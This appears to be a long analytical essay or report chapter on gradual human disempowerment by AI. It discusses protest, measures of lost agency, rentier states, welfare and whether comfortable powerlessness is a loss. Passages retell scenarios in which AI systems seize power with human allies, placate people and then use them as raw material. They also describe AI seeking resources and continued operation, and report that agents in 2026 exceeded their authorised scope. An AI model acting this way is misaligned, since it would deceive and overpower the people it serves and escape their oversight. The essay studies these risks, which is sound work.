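Jedlička is surely right that a smooth, unopposed decline is implausible, but his examples also support the opposing argument. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. The screenwriters did better because the studios needed them, but a strike by people nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone.

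Duvenaud argues that mass protest could hasten the loss of freedom. He says governments can tolerate roadblocks and civil disobedience now because most people have jobs and can't protest all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, he thinks a state that allowed protests as effective as today's would collapse, so governments would crack down. They would also no longer need to let people move about freely to get to work. His interviewer saw a tension in people losing power because they had become so good at making trouble, and Duvenaud accepted that description. His claim depends on the crackdown succeeding, and Jedlička criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for likewise assuming that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolution.

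The two sides are closer than they seem. Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that a gradual decline might go on for a long time before unrest broke out. Protest is most likely to succeed while armies, power stations and tax offices still depend on human workers. Organising in those years could change the outcome, but waiting until full automation would probably be too late.

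### AI on the citizen's side

AI could also give people more influence than they have now. In 2026 the policy researcher Séb Krier sketched a form of government that people would lead with the help of AI agents. For example, a city might plan to cut a night bus. The report is 300 pages long and the hearing is on a Tuesday morning, so a cleaner who takes that bus home would never get involved today. Her agent could read the report, notice that the forecast left out shift workers, find 200 other passengers with the same problem and draft an amendment for them to approve. She would still decide what she wanted, and the council would be much more likely to hear about it.

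The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, handing decisions to AI that shares their aims might give them more effective control over what happens, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. This is plausible if control means getting the results one wants, but people who always got good results from machines would lose practice at judging those results.

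Duvenaud agrees that faithful AI is the best reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough. He argues that good advice doesn't remove conflicts. Many people could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it sometimes made it more likely. He also argues that governments may not let citizens have fully faithful AI. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI should refuse to help build a bomb. Hate speech is more disputed, and a government might also want the AI to refuse to organise a very effective protest. Officials could end up with AI that does whatever they say while everyone else gets a restricted version. The cleaner's agent might then write to the council for her but refuse to help her blockade the bus depot.

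Companies and states would have AI too. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, another blog post, gives an example in which individuals hold 60% of the agency in the world, corporations 20% and states 20%. If AI made individuals three times as effective, but corporations and states ten times as effective because they could afford to run far more of it, the individual share would fall from 60% to about 31%, even though every person could do more than before. If AI multiplied everyone's effectiveness equally, the shares would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure agency in such units, but they show that the cleaner's share of influence depends on how much AI helps the bus company as well as how much it helps the cleaner.

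A defender of AI agents could reply that corporations and states consist of people. Shareholders with tireless agents could catch a manager who ignored their interests, and voters could catch a minister who did the same. That would be a real gain, but it would help less with competitive pressure, because a company's shareholders might all dislike what it was doing and still not want it to stop while its rivals carried on.

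The interviewer suggests that AI might eventually help rival countries to stop together, if they built a system that all of them could inspect and trusted it to enforce their agreements. Duvenaud thinks something like this could work, but that the outcome will depend on the order of events. People now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating. Over time, coordination should become easier while human influence shrinks, so he asks whether people will still have enough influence to shape the agreements by the time they become possible.

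### How anyone would know

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, point out that there is no widely accepted way to track this loss. The labour share is the easiest measure to use, because statistical offices already publish it. But in the United States it began falling around 2000, long before today's AI, and wages are only one source of influence.

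Counting the decisions machines make on their own is also misleading. Computer programs place most of the orders on large stock exchanges, but many of these programs carry out people's instructions. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a third blog post, makes the same point about programmers, who may have more power if AI writes all their code. The share of firms that use AI therefore can't show whether people are losing influence.

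The post suggests testing whether people who approve AI decisions are really checking them. For example, a benefits officer might have to approve 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. Her managers could mix in 20 claims that the AI had wrongly refused. Her review is a real check if she catches 18 of them, but a formality if she catches only one. One reader replied that oversight can fail in ways this test would miss. The officer might notice an error but keep quiet for fear of being blamed, or report it to an office that responds too slowly.

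In a RAND study, Moon and Boudreaux propose looking at who can settle a decision. A group is a decisive coalition if its members can together determine the outcome, and it is minimal if losing any member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux would track the size and membership of minimal coalitions and how decisive power is distributed. On a nine-member board that votes by majority, any five members form a minimal coalition, so there are 126 of them. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace people on the board.

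| AI members | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 |
| 1 | 56 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the first AI member removes more than half of the ways people could decide without AI. With four AI members, people still have a majority, but they have to be unanimous to win without an AI's vote. The smallest winning coalitions stay the same size throughout, so it is important to also record who is in them.

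AI can also control a decision without having a vote. Suppose all nine board members are people, choosing between a park, a school and housing for an empty site. Three rank the park first, then the school, then housing. Three rank the school first, then housing, then the park, and the other three rank housing first, then the park, then the school. The park beats the school, the school beats housing, and housing beats the park, each by six votes to three. An AI that schedules the votes can therefore produce any of the three outcomes. To get the park, it has the board choose first between the school and housing, which the school wins, and then between the school and the park. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and they list it as one of three ways AI can erode agency, along with removing people from decisions and giving AI systems decision-making power of their own.

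In their model, the loss is complete when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems or of one dictator, so reaching this point would not by itself show that machines were in charge.

Some researchers would like a single index of power, modelled on the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Such an index would be hard to interpret, though easy to publish. A country that scored 90 out of 100 for its elections and 10 for its ability to run the power grid without AI would average 50, the same as a country that scored 50 on both. The average would hide how little the first country's elections could still change. The agency score that Sienicki and Sienicki use has a similar weakness, since it doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest.

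None of these measures yet shows that people are collectively losing influence to AI, but this is only slightly reassuring because the measures designed to detect such a loss are still proposals. Moon and Boudreaux want governments and other organisations to track the proposed measures over the years, since no single change is likely to look alarming. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return to human decision-making. For example, a tax office could switch off its AI for a week every year, as long as it still employed people who could assess tax returns.

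## Whether people without power would stay alive

The contented wards described earlier live long lives because their keepers look after them. Many writers on AI doubt that anyone would keep looking after people who had nothing to offer and no way to object. They argue that governments and employers have provided for people largely because they needed them or had reason to fear them. Full automation would end both the need and the fear, leaving people dependent on goodwill that could be withdrawn.

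This argument is about security, so a century in which everyone ate well would not refute it. A tenant whose landlord can evict her at any moment is insecure even if he never does. The argument depends on why governments have looked after people so far, what automation would take away, and how long goodwill lasts.

### Being needed and being heard

Kulveit and colleagues take the historical part of their argument from sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government to rulers' need for taxpayers and soldiers. Later, the need for educated workers and willing conscripts gave states reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even tax collection is practical only because most people pay without resisting. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling to make their countries richer, and both countries became democracies within about two generations.

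But being needed has often failed to keep people alive. Caribbean sugar planters depended entirely on enslaved workers, yet worked so many of them to death that they had to keep buying more. The Chinese government needed its peasants' harvests, but its own policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of peasants between 1959 and 1961. Amartya Sen has argued that no major famine has ever struck an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because a government that faces voters and newspapers has a strong reason to act in time. If he is right, being able to complain and punish a government protects people better than being useful to it. Losing every job would then be less dangerous than losing the vote, although people who lost their jobs might go on to lose the vote as well.

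### Governments that live on oil

A government that lives mainly on oil or minerals needs its citizens' work and taxes much less than other governments do. Political scientists call such a country a "rentier state". Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, or can affect who stays in power. A government that gets its money from oil earns nothing extra by building a school, so it has less reason to build one. They argue that AGI would cause the same loss of incentive in every country as economies came to run on AI, and they call this the "intelligence curse".

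Drago and Laine expect a curse from AI to be stronger than the curse of oil. Oil runs out eventually, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. AI would keep improving and could do the work of those soldiers and officials. Competition would make matters worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers reached shares like those, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was setting in.

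One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion. This is weak evidence, because minerals bring in no money until they are mined, and decades of war would have kept the country poor anyway. A better comparison, which they take from Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had the same ruler throughout that period, who had taken power in the 1970s, when the country was very poor. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

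Eibl and Hertog think the difference came from fear. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and they spent oil money on clinics and schools to win people away from it. Only a lasting mass movement that aims to take over the central government gives a ruler good reason to spend on everyone, and oil lets him pay for soldiers as well as clinics. A ruler can wait for a riot to end, or buy off a few plotting generals. Separatists want their own state, so better clinics across the whole country won't satisfy them, and rulers usually send troops instead.

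They tested this on countries around the world. Over the 15 years after such a movement appeared, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich states that faced no such threat, and access to health care and education was more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed, and countries without oil showed no similar benefit. Rebellions don't break out at random, so countries that had them may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that rulers who didn't need their citizens were generous mainly when they feared them, which is worrying for people who could no longer rebel.

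The word "curse" may exaggerate the harm oil does to the average country. Most studies find that people in oil-rich states have worse health and schooling, but most of them compare oil states with other countries of the same income, and oil itself raises income. Suppose that without oil, a country would have an income of $3,000 per person and 80 of every thousand children would die. With oil, its income is $12,000 and 60 die. Oil has saved children's lives, but comparing the country with a manufacturing country that has the same income and where only 15 die makes oil look harmful. Eibl and Hertog mention a few studies that avoid this mistake, and these find that natural resources improve human development.

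Political scientists also disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Early comparisons between countries found that oil producers were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Critics reply that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries, mostly in the 1970s, so the earlier history is weak evidence about rulers who control the money themselves. Other researchers attribute the apparent pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. Drago and Laine cite a study that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

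Norway is the best-known exception. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with an honest civil service, working courts and an inquisitive press, before it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But about 70% of the state's revenue comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. Norway's experience is a good reason to strengthen institutions before a windfall arrives, but Norwegians have never had to defend theirs in a country that didn't need their work.

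Gulf monarchies cut benefits to their citizens after the oil price fell in 2014. The United Arab Emirates stopped subsidising petrol in 2015. Saudi Arabia cut state employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later. In January 2018 it introduced a 5% sales tax, and within days the king ordered extra monthly payments to state employees to compensate. When the oil price collapsed again in 2020, the government tripled the tax to 15%. Saudis could not vote their rulers out, but the rulers still reversed or compensated for some of these measures, and they did not leave citizens without food. They also took more when they were short of money. Rulers of a fully automated economy would rarely be short of money, so they would have less reason to make cuts, but they might also have less reason to reverse them.

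### Whether the need and the fear would really end

As customers, people who no longer worked would have very little influence if their money came from the government. The government could stop the payments and spend the same money itself, and companies would sell just as much.

Fear of revolt is harder to rule out as a reason for rulers to share wealth. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but a small share can start one, and that paying people directly prevents conflict most effectively. A calculating ruler would therefore share generously, or perhaps not at all. This reasoning applies only if people can fight, however. Drago and Laine expect AI to help governments spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless.

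This part of the argument depends on automating the army and the police as well as the economy. A country could let machines grow its food and build its houses while requiring by law that soldiers and police officers be human. Its rulers would still have to worry about whether those people would obey orders. Few countries would find it easy to keep a human army if their neighbours had automated theirs, but a human police force would be less of a disadvantage because it doesn't have to fight other countries' forces.

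### How long goodwill lasts

Barnett and colleagues, who work for the automation company Mechanize, are confident that people would share the wealth. They point out that social spending, which includes pensions, health care and help for families, has risen in developed countries from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. As countries grew richer, they spent more on the people who find it hardest to work, such as the old and the disabled. The rich have not stopped this, which Barnett and colleagues take as proof that the rich can't. They argue that if the rich controlled politics, progressive income tax would have disappeared long ago.

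They compare the future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In this comparison, humanity would be in the position of the citizens, with robots doing the migrants' work. But even if people didn't have to work, they might have no leverage over the state, as the migrants have none in Qatar. Migrants there usually have to go home when their employers no longer need them, which humanity could not do.

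In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht answers Mechanize by arguing that laws, habits and old loyalties would keep welfare going for years after full automation, but would slowly wear away. He rejects the view that kindness is a "thin veneer" over raw power and would vanish as soon as people could no longer defend arrangements that suit them. He also rejects the "deep utopia" view that people will share whenever there is enough to go around. People now pay for one another's unemployment benefits partly because they could lose their own jobs. The owners of an automated economy would not share that risk, and their grandchildren might never have met anyone who did. Eventually they might prefer to spend the money on something else, or take offence at how recipients spent it. By then, recipients could no longer strike or boycott effectively.

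Leicht admits that a century of rising welfare spending is hard to argue with. He even adds, in Mechanize's favour, that spending kept rising after smaller professional armies replaced mass ones, which should have weakened ordinary people's bargaining position. But the rise can't settle the dispute, because ordinary people's power also increased for much of that time, as poor men and then women won the vote and trade unions grew. Spending should have risen whether it came from generosity, as countries got richer, or from leverage, as more people gained it. Better evidence would come from people who receive support without having any power of their own.

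Pensioners don't quite lack power, since they vote and have paid into the system. People with severe intellectual disabilities come closer, since many of them will never work, vote or protest, and rich countries spend a great deal on their care. This is probably the best evidence Barnett and colleagues have. But disabled people have parents and siblings who vote, and any family can have a disabled child.

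The worst case on record shows how much such allies matter. Between 1939 and 1941, the Nazi government murdered about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes, whom its propaganda called a burden on the healthy. Relatives and clergy protested, and in August 1941 Hitler halted the gassing programme, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and drugs until the war ended. The patients couldn't protect themselves, and the little protection they got came from people whose loyalty the government still wanted in wartime. The Nazis had a murderous ideology, so the case doesn't predict how an ordinary government would behave. But if only a small elite had any power, everyone else would have no such allies.

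Foreign aid is a cleaner test, because the people who receive it can't vote in the donor country, and most have no relatives there. The American programme against HIV began in 2003 and, by the US government's estimate, had saved about 25 million lives by 2025. That year, a new administration froze or cancelled much of the country's foreign aid within weeks and shut down USAID, the agency that distributed most of it. Foreign aid had made up about 1% of the federal budget. Leicht takes the cuts as evidence that being cheap and effective does not protect a programme from people who ask why they should pay for it. The longer history supports both sides, because goodwill kept millions of strangers alive for more than twenty years before one election endangered many of them.

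A small yearly risk of a bad decision is tolerable if people can reverse the decision, but the risk adds up if they can't. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that whoever controls the machines permanently stops providing for people. The table shows the chance that this support would still exist in later years.

| Yearly chance that support ends for good | After 50 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
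|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 61% | 13% | Less than 0.01% |

Nobody knows the real figure, and it could change over time. If it began at 0.5% and shrank each year by 2% of its value, the support would have a 78% chance of lasting forever. So dependence doesn't have to end badly, but something would have to keep making support harder to withdraw. Leicht expects it to become easier to withdraw, because he thinks the habits behind it would weaken with each generation. He is probably right if nothing replaces those habits, though there is little evidence of how fast they would fade.

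### From hunger to extinction

If support were withdrawn, a great many people could die without humanity going extinct. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, partly because human flourishing takes substantial resources. But people need far fewer resources to stay alive than to flourish, and a small population needs fewer still. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate argument. Because people live all over the world in very different conditions, someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could stop the disaster and why no group anywhere could survive it and adapt.

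In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. They sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends the killing: nobody, states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or AI systems. They illustrate each with a story and, like Sienicki and Sienicki, give no probabilities.

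In their story of unintended extinction, robots gain legal rights and the vote, and soon outnumber people both as customers and as voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they are a poor minority by then, and most of them starve. This is an extreme form of absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues point out that things made mostly by machine thinking might stay cheap even then, so a person who couldn't afford bread might still have endless films and an enchanting virtual companion.

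By rough arithmetic, a hectare of solar panels can already bring in more than ten times as much money as a hectare of wheat. Wheat fields survive partly because the world needs only so much electricity, and panels on about 1% of farmland could generate all that it uses today. Demand would have to grow about a hundredfold before panels needed all the farmland, and deserts and rooftops could take many of them first. However, if machines doubled the demand for electricity every three years, it would grow a hundredfold in about twenty years. A law that reserved enough land for food would prevent the famine, so it would happen only if people couldn't pass or enforce such a law. Giving machines the vote is one way people could lose that power, and probably the easiest to avoid.

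A hostile state could kill people more directly. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a government that runs on AI and comes to treat its people as a security risk. Such a state might be brutal, but it would have to be very strange to kill everyone, because human rulers have friends and families. War is a more believable cause of mass death. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments program their drone fleets to strike back automatically if an enemy crosses a certain line. Each strike crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop would look weak at home. In another story, robotics companies go to war with governments, and one company releases a deadly germ after vaccinating its own staff. Most of the dead in both stories are bystanders. A fully automated chain of command would have no one to do what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he correctly judged that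 a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

AI systems might also pursue aims of their own. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that such a system might seek resources and continued operation whatever its final goal was, because these help with almost any task. It wouldn't have to hate anyone, and its behaviour would depend on how its makers built and constrained it. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which is close to the argument that began this section, two AI systems seize power with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while they still need them, and quietly build enough robots to run the economy alone. Then they use every living thing, including people, as raw material. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies repeatedly acted outside the scope that people had authorised. Developers therefore can't yet rely on their systems to stay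 within limits, although breaking out of a test is far less than taking over a country. Such systems could also kill people who hadn't lost power beforehand, so keeping power would not be enough to prevent this.

Machines could break down. If the same software controlled power, water and food deliveries, one fault could stop all three at once, and a large city would run short of food within days. Today an engineer might get the pumps working again by hand, but after a few generations of full automation, perhaps nobody would know how. A long failure could kill billions, though people who lived near clean water and good soil would have a chance of surviving, especially if some of them still farmed by hand for pleasure. A government could improve those chances fairly cheaply by keeping stores of seed and tools and paying some people to practise old skills. But it might neglect the stores if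 nobody had needed them for a hundred years.

Critch and Tsimerman leave out falling birth rates because they write only about people who are killed. With modern medicine, women need to have about 2.1 children each on average to keep a population steady. If the average fell to 1.4 everywhere, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before, and 8 billion people would shrink to 1 million in about 22 generations, or roughly 650 years. At 0.7, close to South Korea's rate in 2023, it would take about 250 years. Full automation could raise or lower the rate. Parents would have more free time and perhaps more money, but some people might prefer artificial partners to human ones. Communities that want large families would also make up a growing share of each generation, which tends to raise the rate again. The decline would be so slow that people would have many chances to reverse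 it. A couple don't need political power to have a child, but they do need a home they can afford and permission to have the child, and people who live as wards might have neither unless their keepers agreed.

### What could keep people alive

If people couldn't defend their interests from day to day, they might set up something in advance to defend them. One possibility is to give everybody a share in the machines. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund paid out 3% a year, each Norwegian would get about $9,000, which is not much in Norway but would feed a person in most of the world. A larger fund in a much richer economy could pay for a comfortable life.

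But owning something is worth little if nobody will enforce the claim. Some people have proposed giving every citizen some compute to use or rent out. Leicht replies that if its owners had no other power, somebody could take it from them. Even voters can lose a payment they count on. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could at least vote against him, and he dropped out of his re-election race shortly before election day. Private accounts would be harder to raid than a public fund, though some people would sell or lose what was in them and end up with nothing.

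A constitution can turn support into a right. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the protection of human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living, and it ordered the legislature to recalculate unemployment benefits. The German constitution also forbids any amendment that would remove the protection of human dignity. People who expected to lose power permanently would want rights like these in place beforehand. But a court has no army, and its rulings work because the government chooses to obey or fears the consequences of refusing. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed citizens work, support in old age and freedom of speech, but within months Stalin's police began executing hundreds of thousands of them.

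Drago and Laine would rather help people keep power than protect them after they lose it. They want to build AI that makes workers more useful, and later to give everyone AI that serves its own user. This would make it harder for a few people to control everything, but it could also give more people access to dangerous tools. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, small groups who want humanity to end use AI simulations to rehearse an attack until the plan has no flaws. Drago and Laine would therefore first strengthen defences against disasters such as engineered diseases. How well this would work depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, which nobody can guarantee.

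The last possibility is to build the protection into the machines. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and engineers could try to make robots that won't fire on one either, whoever gives the order. Machines that ran farms and power stations could be built to supply people with food and heat before anything else. If this worked, people would not have to rely on the kindness of owners or officials, and the protection wouldn't fade as old habits did.

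Designing the machines to keep people alive would have to work extremely well, and no one yet knows how to check that a system will keep its priorities after decades of upgrades. If a president or a company can rewrite those priorities, people's lives depend on that president or company, but if nobody can, any mistake in the original design is permanent. The machines might, for example, go on enforcing a miscalculated food ration. Requiring a court, a parliament and a public vote to agree on every change would reduce both dangers, as long as all three remained independent of whoever ran the machines.

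## Whether a comfortable life without power is a loss

Suppose the machines never fail, their priorities never drift, nobody tampers with them, and people stay safe, healthy and content for as long as humanity lasts. People choose their own meals, friends and hobbies, so they have more freedom than the contented wards described earlier. But machines decide all the important questions, such as which laws to pass, where cities grow and which diseases to cure first, and nobody can overrule them.

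No one knows how to build such machines, but the case is still useful because it removes the usual objection to powerlessness, that the comfort might not last. If people in this world still lack something, agency must be worth having for its own sake as well as for protection. However, anyone who has learned from history to distrust unaccountable rulers will probably distrust these machines too, even though the case assumes that the comfort lasts, and may mistake that distrust for a judgement about the value of agency.

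### The kindly master

Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. He takes the idea from ancient Rome. He told the magazine Persuasion that being free there meant having no master, and that the standard image of unfreedom was a slave with a kind master. If freedom is the absence of interference, this slave is largely free while his master leaves him alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people find this deeply counterintuitive, since the master could start whipping him whenever he liked.

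For Pettit, freedom is the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when the people under it have no control over its use. A speed limit interferes with drivers but need not dominate them, because they can challenge it or vote for someone who will change it. One of Pettit's examples of domination is the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald adores his wife Nora and forbids her little except macaroons, but she can do as she likes only because he lets her.

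In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that pets are still pets even when their owners are kind. He thinks a friendly AI would dominate people even if it consulted everybody before it acted, because they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can eventually overthrow a government that won't listen. He also expects people to work at pleasing the machines, as dogs please their owners. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes slaves who similarly adapt their behavior to their master's interests, which lets him control them without interfering.

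People whose comfort is certain have no reason to flatter the machines or worry about annoying them. But the machines could still treat people badly if they wanted to, and Sparrow thinks that alone is enough for domination. He accepts that people might stay free if the machines were designed so that they could never want to harm anyone, but he doubts that anybody could build such a superintelligence, or that it would count as an agent.

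Rousseau thought that depending on other people threatens freedom but depending on things does not. A village depends on rain it can't control, but the rain isn't its master. Machines with no will of their own might be more like rain, and then nobody would dominate the people they looked after, except perhaps the long-dead engineers who designed them. The people being looked after would still have no say in anything important. If that seems bad even without domination, part of what they lack must be self-government, and the example of the kindly master, which is about domination, doesn't show what self-government is worth.

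Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere with anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or meet him as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Some atheists do, including Christopher Hitchens, who compared heaven to a "celestial North Korea". For everyone else, Luck's comparison is a good reason to doubt that domination always makes things worse overall. Domination could still be a loss, since a believer could think that God's goodness more than makes up for some lost freedom. Luck also points out that Pettit himself wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep a free republic going.

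### Contentment as evidence

The people in this world say they are happy with it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained why such reports can mislead. Like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, people often stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who saw nothing unhealthy about their living conditions until a government programme taught them otherwise.

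People who grew up under the machines might be content for the same reason, so their contentment is weak evidence that they lack nothing. But these women, like Sen's contented labourer, were physically deprived, whereas the contentment of healthy people under the machines could hide only their lack of power. The value that people raised in democracies place on voting might be just as much a product of upbringing.

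Elster's remedy is to ask how a preference formed. The fox changes his mind without noticing, to escape frustration, whereas a Buddhist monk deliberately trains himself to want less. Elster objects only to the fox's kind of change. If people knew a lot about self-government, had thought about it seriously and still preferred to leave things to machines, their preference would deserve respect. People's contentment would therefore be more convincing if machines taught them history honestly instead of hiding it.

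People who have lived both with and without self-government are better witnesses. In 1933 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, agreed to suspend its parliament, and from 1934 a commission appointed by Britain ran the country without elections. Newfoundland became much more prosperous during the Second World War, largely thanks to American and Canadian military bases. Yet after fourteen years without a parliament, most voters still wanted one. In a referendum in June 1948, about 45% voted to restore self-government, 41% voted to join Canada, and only 14% voted to keep the commission for another five years. Joining Canada won a second vote the following month. These results don't show that voters valued self-government for its own sake, because they had practical complaints about the commission, which was far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

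### A catastrophe that kills nobody

In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also counts it as an existential catastrophe if civilisation survives but gets locked into a terrible form "with little or no value", which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. According to the EA Forum, he distinguishes dystopias by whether none, only some, or most or all of the people living in them want them. A comfortable world run by machines might belong to the last group. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if living standards held up, losing the ability to direct resources towards chosen ends would be "an enormous loss of human potential".

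Comfortable lives for billions of people clearly have some value, so this world is a catastrophe only by comparison with something much better. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, and whether this world qualifies can depend on which is used. Suppose people who stay in charge have a 2% chance of a magnificent future worth 1,000 points and otherwise die out, while life under the machines is worth 50 points for certain. Handing over power reduces the best possible outcome from 1,000 to 50, an enormous loss of potential, but raises the expected value from 20 to 50. If the chance of the magnificent future were 10%, handing over power would reduce the expected value too, from 100 to 50.

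The definitions also differ about whose potential counts. Bostrom's covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include machines. If machines filled the galaxy with happy and creative beings, life from Earth would have done very well by his definition, even if people no longer decided anything. Kulveit and colleagues would still see a loss, because they care about people's ability to pursue ends they have chosen. That judgment depends on agency having value, so it can't be an independent reason to believe that agency has value.

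A loss of humanity's potential also doesn't have to make anyone's life worse. A woman who spends her days with her garden and her grandchildren might be no worse off if humanity never gets to decide its own future in space ten thousand years from now.

### How much influence people have now

A hedonist would see no loss in this world, because everyone feels fine. Someone who thinks agency matters could still consider the loss small, because most people already have little influence on world affairs. Statisticians have put an average American's chance of deciding a presidential election at about one in 60 million, and a shopkeeper in Beijing has no vote in national elections, yet both can live good lives.

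Many people feel this lack of influence. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 3,594 people, respondents rated their agreement that "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives. The average was 5.07 on a scale from 1 to 7. About four in five respondents were in groups that considered AI in government, which may have raised the average.

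Losing a little influence is not necessarily a small loss. If one woman's vote were taken away, she would lose almost no influence, but most people would consider it a serious wrong, mainly because it would mark her as counting for less than her neighbours. If machines took everybody's vote at once, no neighbour would rank above her, so that particular insult would disappear.

However, people would also lose the ability to change things together. In 2015 Irish voters changed their constitution by referendum to allow same-sex marriage, and many emigrants flew home to take part. Machines might have changed the law sooner, but then the voters could not have said they had done it themselves. Most people have the most influence where they live. A father who persuades the council to put a crossing outside his daughter's school has changed something that matters to him, and machines could leave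 many decisions like that to people.

### Aristocrats and other minds

Duvenaud uses the decline of the English aristocracy as a warning. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay on wages falling below subsistence, drew the opposite lesson in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He says that few people now regret the aristocrats' loss of power, that individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse because the economy was growing, and that most other people ended up better off. He thinks peaceful human disempowerment might be good for similar reasons. AI systems might have aims that deserve respect, as grown-up children do, and he sees no impartial reason to favour biological minds over silicon ones. In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that the word "disempowerment" covers both a world where people receive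 less than 1% of income but live very well and much worse worlds.

A reader, Ian Turner, asked what people could offer in trade to machines that did everything better, and whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. Barnett replied that people could live off property, as retirees do, and that every individual is already at the mercy of the rest of society but relies on the law for protection. Their exchange is mostly about whether the comfort would last, and this case assumes it would.

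A different flaw in the comparison is that English aristocrats lost power only until they were roughly equal to everyone else. Their descendants can still stand for office or campaign against inheritance tax. People ruled by machines would have no say at all, so they would fall well below equality. Much of the aristocrats' power was also power over other people, which is why its loss made society fairer. People who govern themselves don't rule over anyone else, unless AI systems have interests that count.

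If AI systems do have such interests, people would have no more right to rule them than aristocrats had to rule tenants. But people could correct that by sharing power, without giving all of it up. If 10 billion people and a trillion digital citizens had one vote each, people would have just under 1% of the votes. People would lose whenever the digital citizens voted together against them, but they would be in a much better position as a minority with equal rights than as wards.

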